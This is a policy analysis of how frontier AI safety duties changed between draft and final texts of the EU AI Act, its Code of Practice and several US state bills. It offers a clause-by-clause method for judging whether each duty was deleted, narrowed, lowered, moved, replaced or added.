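# How frontier AI safety provisions changed between draft and final legislative text

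## How bills and codes are drafted, and how to tell whether a safety duty was weakened

Frontier AI safety laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, in the hope of preventing disasters such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that takes down a power grid. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and a Code of Practice on how developers can comply with it followed in 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature then passed SB 53 in 2025, and it became law. New York enacted the RAISE Act at the end of 2025, and Illinois enacted a law on outside audits in 2026. In Congress, the 2026 bills include a proposal to override state laws of this kind.

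The wording of these texts changed a good deal between first draft and final form. People who wanted strict rules tend to describe the changes as a surrender to industry, while companies tend to describe them as fixes to unworkable drafts. Either side can be right about some clauses but not others, so the texts have to be compared clause by clause.

### Which models the laws cover, and why they count operations

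A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but there is no agreed definition more exact than that. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds three kinds in use: some compare a model with today's best, some add the potential for dangerous capabilities as a criterion, and some, mainly in statutes, are based on the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers a comparative definition, under which a frontier model is at most a year behind the state of the art, but notes that regulators more often use figures for computing power, revenue or spending. Regulators have good reason to do so, because a company planning a training run needs to know whether the law applies but cannot know how its model will rank against unreleased rivals.

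The final wording of SB 1047, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), defined "critical harm" to include chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did the same. The EU's list is broader. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act, includes disinformation and discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and self-replicating models. A cut to the EU list can therefore remove a lot of text without changing how it covers catastrophic risks.

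Legislators usually decide which models are in scope by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. An Nvidia A100 processor running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 5,000 processors would take about ten and a half weeks to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and about two years to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26.

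Training compute is an attractive measure mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and an outsider such as the company renting out the processors can check it. It also tends to rise with a model's abilities and cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler defend it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They think tests of the model itself should then determine which precautions it needs.

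The number of training operations is a crude measure of danger, and it may be getting cruder. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model can also gain ability after training if its developer lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at an answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24, well under the EU's threshold, in a model that uses these methods. Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful for a first screening. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, partly addresses the problem by allowing the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and to change the threshold itself.

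Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they count different activities toward it. The European Commission's text of Recital 111 includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of synthetic training data, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run.

The compute threshold determines how many models a law covers. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025 and only two exceeded 10^26. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore have exempted about 28 models, and the EU's choice of 10^25 was the outcome of a negotiation. The computing power behind frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so even an unamended threshold covers more models each year.

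### Where the wording changes

In the EU, the European Commission writes the proposal. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament each work out their own version, then try to settle their differences in informal meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*). Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, counts 973 of these closed-door meetings between 2019 and 2024. The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise, so a reader who obtains the table can see what each side gave up, though not why. The wording rarely changes after the negotiators reach a deal, because any amendment would mean renegotiating it.

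An EU law therefore has at least three drafts, and a final clause can be weaker than the Parliament's version, stronger than the Council's and absent from the Commission's. The Commission is not always neutral in negotiations. Del Monte cites an expert who argues that it tends to defend its original proposal.

California's process produces more versions of a bill. Committees in both houses can amend it, and SB 1047 had ten amended versions between March and August 2024. The least visible stage is the "suspense file" of the two appropriations committees, which handle any bill likely to cost the state at least $50,000. CalMatters (2025) reports that the committees announce their decisions each May and August after private discussions, and that in the summer of 2024 they stopped about a third of the 830 bills on the file.

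Bills that survive the suspense file may be amended. *A Look at Recent Suspense File Actions* (Micheli, 2023) lists "do pass as amended" among the possible outcomes, and the public explanation can be very brief. For one cannabis bill, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2025) mentions only amendments "related to hemp flower and technical amendments". The committees exist to weigh costs, but their amendments can go beyond costs. SB 1047's safety standard fell from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" at this stage. The governor can then sign or veto the bill but cannot edit it.

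New York's governor can in effect edit bills through a process described in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government. The governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill changing it, usually between January and March. The governor's office and the legislative leaders negotiate the changes in private, and their agreement is informal. The original wording is the law until the second bill takes effect, so for some weeks the law can include duties that everyone involved has already agreed to replace.

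Some chapter amendments correct a wrong cross-reference, while others make major changes to a law. Littler, an employment law firm, describes one that would delay by a year the state's Trapped at Work Act, which had been due to take effect immediately. The RAISE Act also went through this process. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers approved it in June 2025 and that the governor signed it on 19 December with significant changes.

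A code of practice is written outside the legislature. According to the European Commission, its AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the EU's code, and they received more than 1,600 written submissions over three rounds of consultation. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Because the code may not add to the Act's obligations, companies could argue that any ambitious measure in an early draft went beyond the law, whether or not the measure would make anyone safer.

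Heavy revision is normal in rule-making. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, followed the provisions of 6,954 US federal regulations from proposal to final rule and found that 57% survived. Agencies dropped 70,279 provisions and added 71,857. The study covered agency rules, not bills, and it used language models to match provisions, so a heavily rewritten provision may be counted as both dropped and added. Even so, it is not unusual for a text to lose two-fifths of its original provisions, so the number of deletions is little evidence that a safety duty was weakened.

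### Comparing two versions of a duty

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, developed a method for a neighbouring problem, the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves and then revise. Zhu takes one commitment at a time, finds its counterpart in the next version and asks whether the change alters how the commitment binds. For a law, where somebody other than the company does the enforcing, six questions bring this out:

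1. Whom does the duty cover?
2. What must they do?
3. To what standard?
4. Who checks?
5. What must they report, and when?
6. What follows a breach?

The sixth question includes when a state can act. A state that can penalise poor precautions only after a disaster has much less power over a developer than one that can act beforehand.

The strength of a duty depends largely on small words. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" as the strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", with "encourage" the weakest. Dropping an item from a list that opens with "including" narrows the duty, because the list fixes what the duty covers. If the list opens with "for example", it only illustrates the duty, which remains in force without it.

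Six kinds of change cover nearly everything that happens to a duty between drafts:

- Deleted: the duty has gone and nothing does its work elsewhere.
- Narrowed: it applies to fewer developers, models or risks.
- Lowered: it applies as before but asks for less, through a softer standard, a later deadline or a smaller fine.
- Moved: it has left the text but survives in another document, such as a code or a regulation. How much survives depends on whether that document binds anyone.
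- Replaced: a different duty aimed at the same risk has taken its place.
- Added: it has no predecessor in the earlier draft.

Committee amendments to a California bill on the disclosure of AI training data made two of these changes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how they narrowed the bill's definition of AI and lowered the required disclosure from "a description" to "a high-level summary". Later drafts sometimes widen a duty or raise what it requires instead.

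The term "substantive safety content" distinguishes duties that matter from those that do not. A duty has substantive safety content if it requires a developer to do something about a risk and if someone other than the developer can detect and penalise a breach. Both conditions are necessary because a strict rule is close to a promise if no outsider can check it, and an easily checked rule may concern only paperwork.

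To apply the test to an invented example, suppose a draft reads: "A developer shall not release a covered model until an independent laboratory has found that it gives no substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer shall send the results to the Attorney General within 30 days. The penalty for a breach is up to $10 million." The final text reads: "A large developer shall publish a framework describing how it assesses whether its models could help in making a biological weapon. The penalty for failing to publish is up to $1 million."

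| Question | Draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of covered models | Large developers only | Narrowed |
| What must they do? | Obtain an outside test and hold back a model that fails | Publish a document | Replaced |
| To what standard? | A finding of no substantial help | None | Deleted |
| Who checks? | The laboratory, then the Attorney General | The Attorney General, who can see only whether the document exists | Lowered |
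| What must they report? | Test results, to the Attorney General, within 30 days | The framework, to the public, with no deadline | Replaced |
| What follows a breach? | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | Lowered |

The final text does not meet the first half of the definition. A developer could publish a framework admitting that it runs no tests, then release a dangerous model, and still comply fully. The smaller fine is the change most likely to make the news, but it matters least here because even a $1 billion fine would only penalize a developer for not publishing a framework.

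Adding the sentence "The developer shall comply with its published framework" restores some substance if the framework promises an outside test, because skipping the test becomes a breach. How much it restores depends on what the developer chose to promise and how freely it can revise the promise later. The clause still fails on the second half if the Attorney General has no way to learn about a skipped test, such as an auditor, a whistleblower or a power to demand records.

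Reporting duties are a borderline case, but they count as substantive. If a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the authorities can act on the report, and a regulator can fine a developer that fails to make one. Such a duty still does less than a duty to guard the weights, because reporting a theft doesn't undo it.

### Shorter texts and first drafts

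The length of a provision is a poor guide to how much removing it would weaken a safety duty. SB 1047's final text listed nine things that a developer's safety and security protocol had to do. One was to describe in detail how the developer would meet its obligations, and a legislator could have struck that item with little effect on safety. A later sentence required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against critical harm. Striking that sentence would have removed the duty to take appropriate measures that the list had left out.

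A longer text can also be weaker, because exceptions add words. The Senate's version of the training-data bill added exemptions, including one for systems that operate aircraft. Counting edits is no more reliable than counting words. Zhu found 15 marked passages in one revision of a company framework. Six were editorial, and the other nine amounted to five substantive changes.

Whether a duty was weakened depends on what the final text is compared with. Reinvent Albany gives a hypothetical case in which the law allows campaign contributions of up to $18,000, the legislature passes a bill cutting the limit to $2,000, and the governor agrees to sign if the figure becomes $12,000. The final limit is a large retreat from the bill, but it is still a third lower than the limit in the old law.

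First drafts of AI laws can cause the same confusion. A sponsor who expects to lose some provisions has reason to ask for more than the minimum, and each EU institution enters a trilogue with a position it intends to bargain over. The experts who drafted the EU code also expected their drafts to change. The European Commission published their first draft in November 2024, after an initial consultation. A month later, it introduced the *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with the reminder that each draft was "a work in progress".

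The first draft is still worth reading closely because it shows what someone with drafting power thought possible. But it is an opening bid, so comparing the final law with it can exaggerate how much a duty was weakened. Comparing the final law with the earlier law has the opposite bias. Frontier developers previously had almost no safety duties of this kind, so nearly any enacted duty looks like progress, even a duty to publish a document that commits the developer to nothing.

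## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, and would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, imposed detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, and left most others unregulated. A model that can draft contracts, write code and answer questions about virology has no single use, so the law would have covered it only when somebody built a high-risk product on it. Generative AI then spread quickly. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the finished Act, links the separate rules for models to that spread.

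Everything in the final Articles 51 to 55 was added after that proposal. Parliament's June 2023 position is a better baseline for judging whether anything was weakened. It was stricter than the final law on some points and looser on others.

### The Council's opt-out and Parliament's Article 28b

The Council settled its position in December 2022. Articles 4a to 4c covered "general purpose AI systems" and still regulated them by use. Under Article 4b, a system that might be put to a high-risk use would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted them in a further legal act. Article 4c exempted a developer from these obligations if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. A developer that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

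Parliament's draft imposed duties on foundation models regardless of how they were later used. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, describes this as perhaps the most significant change from the Commission and Council drafts. Parliament defined a foundation model as a general model, trained at scale on broad data, that others could adapt to many tasks. It set no size threshold, so the same duties would have applied to a small university model as to OpenAI's GPT-4. They would also have applied to models released free as open source.

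Article 28b required a developer to do the following before putting a model on the market:

- show that it had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- document the risks that it could not mitigate
- build the model to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct a model or shut it down), safety and cybersecurity, and evaluate it for them
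- use only training data that had gone through checks for suitability and bias
- write technical documentation for companies building on the model, and run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, another law firm's summary, calls these obligations "extremely far-reaching and complex".

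Parliament had already weakened the article before negotiating with the national governments. A working draft of 14 April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, required developers to involve independent experts both in their risk work and in evaluating the model. By June, both clauses called for appropriate methods "such as" the involvement of independent experts, so a developer could have complied using only its own staff.

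Other duties in the April draft were dropped before the June vote. They would have required developers to collect identity documents and a signed promise of lawful use from their business customers, check samples of how those customers used the model, and notify national authorities of serious incidents.

Parliament's text was weakest on enforcement. The European Parliament (2023) wanted the AI Office to monitor foundation models, hold a "regular dialogue" with their developers and keep a record of large training runs, but the office could not have fined anyone. National authorities would have handled penalties, capped at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 28b. Most of the regulators enforcing these demanding duties would have had no staff able to test a frontier model.

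### The French, German and Italian paper

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing statutory rules for foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), based on a copy of the paper, reports that the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period instead of untested norms. Developers would publish model cards, which TechInformed describes as short documents about a model. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that there would be no sanctions at first.

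A code that nobody can enforce has no substantive safety content, however well written. The word "mandatory" had little effect in the proposal because a developer that ignored the code would not have been fined, at least at first.

Companies had lobbied for this outcome, or something close to it, for more than a year. OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. That autumn the pressure came from European model developers, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. The French and German governments took the position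 the firms had asked for, but this does not prove that lobbying changed their minds, since both governments had industrial reasons of their own to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

The first of the paper's two arguments was that the law should regulate uses of AI. The three governments wrote that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". This describes many everyday harms well. For example, whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on which applicants it screens and how closely a person reviews the results. The company using the tool knows these things, but the developer of the underlying model knows neither. The Act's high-risk chapter is based on the same reasoning.

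The argument for regulating uses alone fails when the company using a model cannot see or repair the fault. If a small firm built a hospital triage assistant on another company's model, a law that regulated only uses would make the firm responsible for the model's reliability, although it could not retrain the model or access the training data. Parliament's negotiators gave this reason in the April draft, which cited the downstream company's lack of control over development and the resulting imbalance of power. Leaving the model out of the law would have moved the burden from a handful of developers to the many European firms that buy from them.

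Regulating only applications also fails for misuse that no one will declare. Someone who asks a chatbot for help growing a pathogen will not register a high-risk use, and a thief who steals model weights has no application for a regulator to inspect. In these cases the developer is the only party the law can usefully address beforehand, because only the developer can test for the dangerous ability, train the model to refuse and guard the weights. The governments partly conceded this by asking developers for model cards, which would be unnecessary if all the risk lay in applications.

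EU legislators took this approach further in 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems whose training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable result, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The rule applies to systems, not models, but it does not depend only on how a system is used.

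The governments had a stronger case when they complained about untested norms. In 2023 no developer could have shown that a large model was interpretable to any agreed standard, and Article 28b did not set one. That is a reason to drop or postpone the interpretability duty, but not to drop incident reports or protection for model weights, which other industries had long practised in some form.

The other argument was that strict rules would leave European firms behind. Compliance has fixed costs, which are a greater burden for Mistral than for Google. But the Act applies to any provider placing a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so American developers selling in Europe face the same duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this rule unchanged in the current text. A size threshold can address the fixed costs, but the three governments did not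 want one. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, their codes would have covered large and small providers alike. They feared that customers would trust European firms less if only the big American ones were bound, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules are mainly a handicap.

AI researchers wrote to the German government on 28 November that an AI Act without foundation models would be "regarded as a historic failure". Later events weakened the case for a special exemption. Mistral had stood for European independence from American technology, but in February 2024, within three months of the deal on the Act and before Parliament had voted on the final text, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. In September 2025, a month after the model duties took effect, Mistral raised €1.7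 billion. Neither event settles the matter. Europe trailed in frontier models before the Act existed, and the Commission could not fine a model developer until August 2026, so any slowing effect of the rules would hardly have had time to show.

### The two-tier deal

The Commission acted as broker. Its December 2023 paper, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, marks changes from a "v2", so it was at least the third version. Under the proposal, providers of all general-purpose models would have to supply documentation, give information to downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate those models, mitigate risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The law would presume that a model posed systemic risk if its training had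 taken more than 10^25 operations.

Parliament had earlier wanted the AI Office to define and record "large training runs", as measured by computing power, but a large run would not have given the developer any extra duties. The Commission's paper applied the serious duties only to models above the computing-power threshold.

Under this compromise, Parliament kept binding rules, backed by penalties, for the most capable models, and France and Germany got an exemption for their own companies, at least for a while. In December 2023 the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but no European model. By outside estimates, Mistral passed it with a model released in July 2024.

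The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December, and most of the Commission's paper went into the final Act. Three differences are notable because they changed the paper's provisions in different directions.

The definition of systemic risk became wider. Under the Commission's December paper, a risk had to both have a significant impact on the market because of the model's reach and involve negative effects on health, safety, security or society. In the final wording, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the impact can come from either the model's reach or those effects. A model with only a few hundred customers might still give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Its developer could have argued under the December wording that the model lacked the necessary reach, but the final wording does not require reach if the impact comes from those effects.

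The final text is softer on developers that stay outside the code of practice. The December paper would have required them to show another adequate way of complying "for approval of the Commission". The final Article 55(2), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, replaces this with "for assessment by the Commission". A company might have had to wait for approval before releasing a model, but an assessment can happen after the model is on sale, and the Act sets no date for it. The duty to show adequate compliance remains, and the Commission can still fine a company whose alternative turns out to be inadequate.

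The third change, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, removed a separate duty for developers in the upper tier to track and report energy consumption. The final text covers energy consumption in the technical documentation instead.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider before it moves a model from below the threshold into the upper tier: number of parameters, quality or size of the training data, computing power, kinds of input and output, test results and degree of autonomy, and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* also describes the procedure for a developer to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria.

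### What became of each Article 28b duty

| Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks, for every foundation model | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, in the upper tier only | Narrowed |
| Consider independent experts for the risk work | The Commission may appoint its own experts | Replaced |
| Document risks that cannot be mitigated | No express duty | Deleted |
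| Evaluate the model, for example with independent experts | Evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in the upper tier only | Narrowed |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and safety | No equivalent | Deleted |
| Reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, in the upper tier only | Narrowed |
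| Apply data governance measures | Document the data and publish a summary of it | Replaced |
| Run a quality management system | No equivalent | Deleted |
| Register the model, with its risks and test results | Notify the Commission, which publishes a list of upper-tier models | Lowered |

The most important duty, to mitigate risk, survived largely intact for frontier models. Developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that stem from a model's development, according to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). "Possible" is if anything broader than Parliament's "reasonably foreseeable". The final Act dropped the duty for thousands of smaller models and for smaller-scale harms. This weakens protection against an engineered epidemic only modestly, provided the threshold picks out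 the right models. It does more to weaken protection against bias in mid-sized models, though the high-risk rules still apply when a company uses such a model for hiring or lending.

Neither the final Act nor the draft Article 28b specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk. A developer that runs a poor evaluation and adds a weak filter has still done some assessment and mitigation, and the Commission would have to show that this was not enough. The code of practice exists largely to fill this gap.

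Independent evaluation fared worse, because outside testing now appears only in recital 114, as an option "as appropriate" alongside the developer's own testing. A recital cannot create a duty by itself. This is slightly weaker than June's "such as" wording, and it drops the outside check that April's draft would have made mandatory for every model. The Commission's power to send in its own experts partly replaces that check. These experts would not depend on the developer for their fee, an advantage over Parliament's version, but they are involved only if the Commission decides to send them, whereas the April draft would have involved experts throughout development.

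The final Act dropped Parliament's requirement that models reach an "appropriate level" of safety, predictability and corrigibility. Much of what was dropped would have had little practical effect, because a regulator could not have proved a breach of an "appropriate level" of predictability, for example, without a way to measure it. Vagueness cannot have been the only reason for the deletion, however, because the Act still requires "adequate" cybersecurity, which is hardly more precise. Standards bodies could have worked out a meaning for "corrigibility" over time, as they may yet do for cybersecurity. The Act now treats loss of control as one of the risks a developer should assess, whereas Parliament's text required developers to build models that could be corrected.

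Dropping the registration duty was the public's biggest loss. The April draft required each database entry to include the model's capabilities and limitations, its computing power, the results of internal and external tests, and every remaining risk with an explanation of why the developer could not mitigate it. Parliament's June position kept this duty and made the EU database freely available to the public. The final Act gives the public only a list of model names. Test results go into technical documentation that the AI Office can request but outsiders cannot. A signed public statement that a known risk remained unsolved would have given journalists, researchers and rival developers something to check, even though companies would probably have written bland entries and some details of dangerous capabilities should not be public.

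### What the final text added

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for the upper tier, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice can fall due during training. Parliament's text required registration before release but no early notice of this kind.

Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The June position had no such duty because Parliament had dropped it after April, and the final text restored it in a different form. Reports now go to the AI Office, which can compare incidents across companies, as well as to the authority of the country where the incident happened.

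The largest addition in the final Act was to give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, sole responsibility for enforcing the model rules and the powers to do so. The Commission can demand documents. According to the recitals of a later European Union implementing regulation, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, including to source code. Article 93 lets it request risk mitigation where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The final Act is clearly stronger than Parliament's version on pre-harm enforcement, because the Commission can take all of these steps before anyone has been harmed.

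Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, compared with €400 million under Parliament's 2% ceiling. The Commission must show intent or negligence to fine a developer, whether for breaking the substantive rules, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93.

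The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

By then the competitiveness argument had returned with much wider support. In October 2024, EU leaders asked for action on the problems described in separate reports by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to simplify the AI Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on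 AI, took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus left the core of the model rules alone. Articles 51 to 55, Annex XIII and the fines in Article 101 stand as they did in 2024. The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission keeps its power to change it. Lawmakers were amending the Act to cut burdens on business, yet they did not touch the duties that France, Germany and Italy had called a threat to innovation less than three years earlier. This suggests that by 2026 few governments saw those duties as the main problem, though it does not prove that compliance costs little. The law's critics were also focused on other provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real", but her complaint concerns overregulation and the demands on high-risk systems.

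The Omnibus's only direct change to the general-purpose chapter removes the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and publishes the result. According to Recital 41, formal approval is unnecessary because a code has limited legal effect and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the law.

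The amendment changes little for developers that have signed the code, because they can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate. The Commission has lost one way to extend the code's influence beyond its signatories but keeps a stronger one, because Article 56(9) still allows it to impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The amendment also leaves Article 55(2) referring to developers who do not follow an "approved" code, although the Act no longer provides for anyone to approve one.

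The Omnibus makes larger changes to the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the products built on models. The office now has exclusive responsibility for a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. This covers, for example, a developer's chatbot that runs on its own model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

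Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in where the office failed to act, but it did not get its way. According to the Council of the EU note, this was the only difference between the two sides on the subject. A national authority can ask the office to look into a suspected breach, and the office has four months to say whether it will. If it declines, the national authority cannot take over the case. One regulator can build up expertise that 27 could not, but if it fails to act, there is now no remedy at national level. Under the Omnibus, the office is to get "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget.

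For these systems, the AI Office gains some of the Act's strongest investigative powers. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy and seal records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also penalise a company that doesn't cooperate by up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The rules for models contain no right to enter premises and no daily penalty, so the office must rely on requests and fines when it investigates whether the model behind a chatbot poses a systemic risk. It may use what it finds in an inspection for any purpose under the Act, so evidence from an inspection over a chatbot could also be used in an investigation of its model. But the office can enter only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers train their models and keep their records in the United States.

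Two smaller amendments also affect model developers. One lets them, subject to safeguards, process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The other rewrites Article 25(4) so that a company supplying an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the system's provider, and can be fined if it does not. This partly addresses the old complaint that downstream firms are responsible for models they cannot inspect. However, the Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules, including this one, to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

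## The EU Code of Practice, from first draft to final text

The Code of Practice supplies much of the detail that the AI Act leaves open about assessing and reducing systemic risks. *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by the Dutch AI policy group ALLAI, calls this voluntary code the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance. Breaking a commitment in the code is not in itself illegal, but the Commission can treat it as a sign that the developer has failed in the underlying legal duty, and fine the developer for that failure.

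Nine of the Code's thirteen independent experts wrote the part on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. They received 354 written submissions on their first draft and 336 on their second, and held separate workshops for model developers.

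The European Commission published its *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November 2024, its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final version of 10 July. The drafters added notes to the December and March drafts explaining what they had changed and why. The notes seldom name the companies behind a request, but they are a better record of reasons than anything that survives from the trilogue on the Act.

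### From seventeen commitments to ten

| Version | Safety and security commitments | Why the number changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 17, then called "measures" | |
| December 2024 | 19 | The drafters split safety from security precautions and made risk evaluation a separate commitment |
| March 2025 | 16 | They moved the risk list to an appendix, merged evidence collection into risk analysis, and merged risk evaluation with release decisions |
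| July 2025 | 10 | They merged six more commitments into others, including those on external evaluation and on protecting staff who report risks |

The number of commitments fell from 19 to 10 because the drafters merged some and moved others, so the lower count alone is not evidence that the Code was weakened. What they deleted was individual duties within the commitments. In March, for instance, they removed a fixed six-monthly cycle for re-running evaluations and a requirement to monitor a model after the developer had withdrawn it from the market. Developers must still protect a withdrawn model's weights until they delete or release them.

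One merger weakened the protection for whistleblowers. In the March draft, companies would "commit to not retaliating" against workers who took information about systemic risks to the authorities. The July text instead lists non-retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture. The change matters most at developers with fewer than 50 employees, because the EU's whistleblower directive still protects staff at larger companies. The drafters had written the March commitment partly for these smaller developers, because the directive's duty to set up reporting channels generally does not apply to them.

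### The list of systemic risks

Under the November draft, companies "will treat" six things as systemic risks: offensive cyber capabilities; help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The December list had five, because the drafters merged automated research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". In March they restored the old name and removed discrimination, leaving four risks. The final July text lists the same four.

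Little was lost when automated research was merged into loss of control, since the March description of that risk still covers models that do AI research on their own. More was lost from the description of manipulation. The November version mentioned election interference and loss of trust in the media, and the December version still mentioned elections. By March, the description covered distorting people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale, with fraud and the manipulation of senior decision-makers among the examples. Risks to democratic processes had moved to a secondary list.

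That secondary list caused the main public dispute over the Code. It also included discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material, under a heading that described them as risks "for potential consideration". A company had to assess one of these risks only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and the company would judge both conditions itself. Critics said that this made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. The March draft still required companies to act, since they "shall additionally select" any risk that met both conditions, but a company could have avoided most of these assessments with a short written justification.

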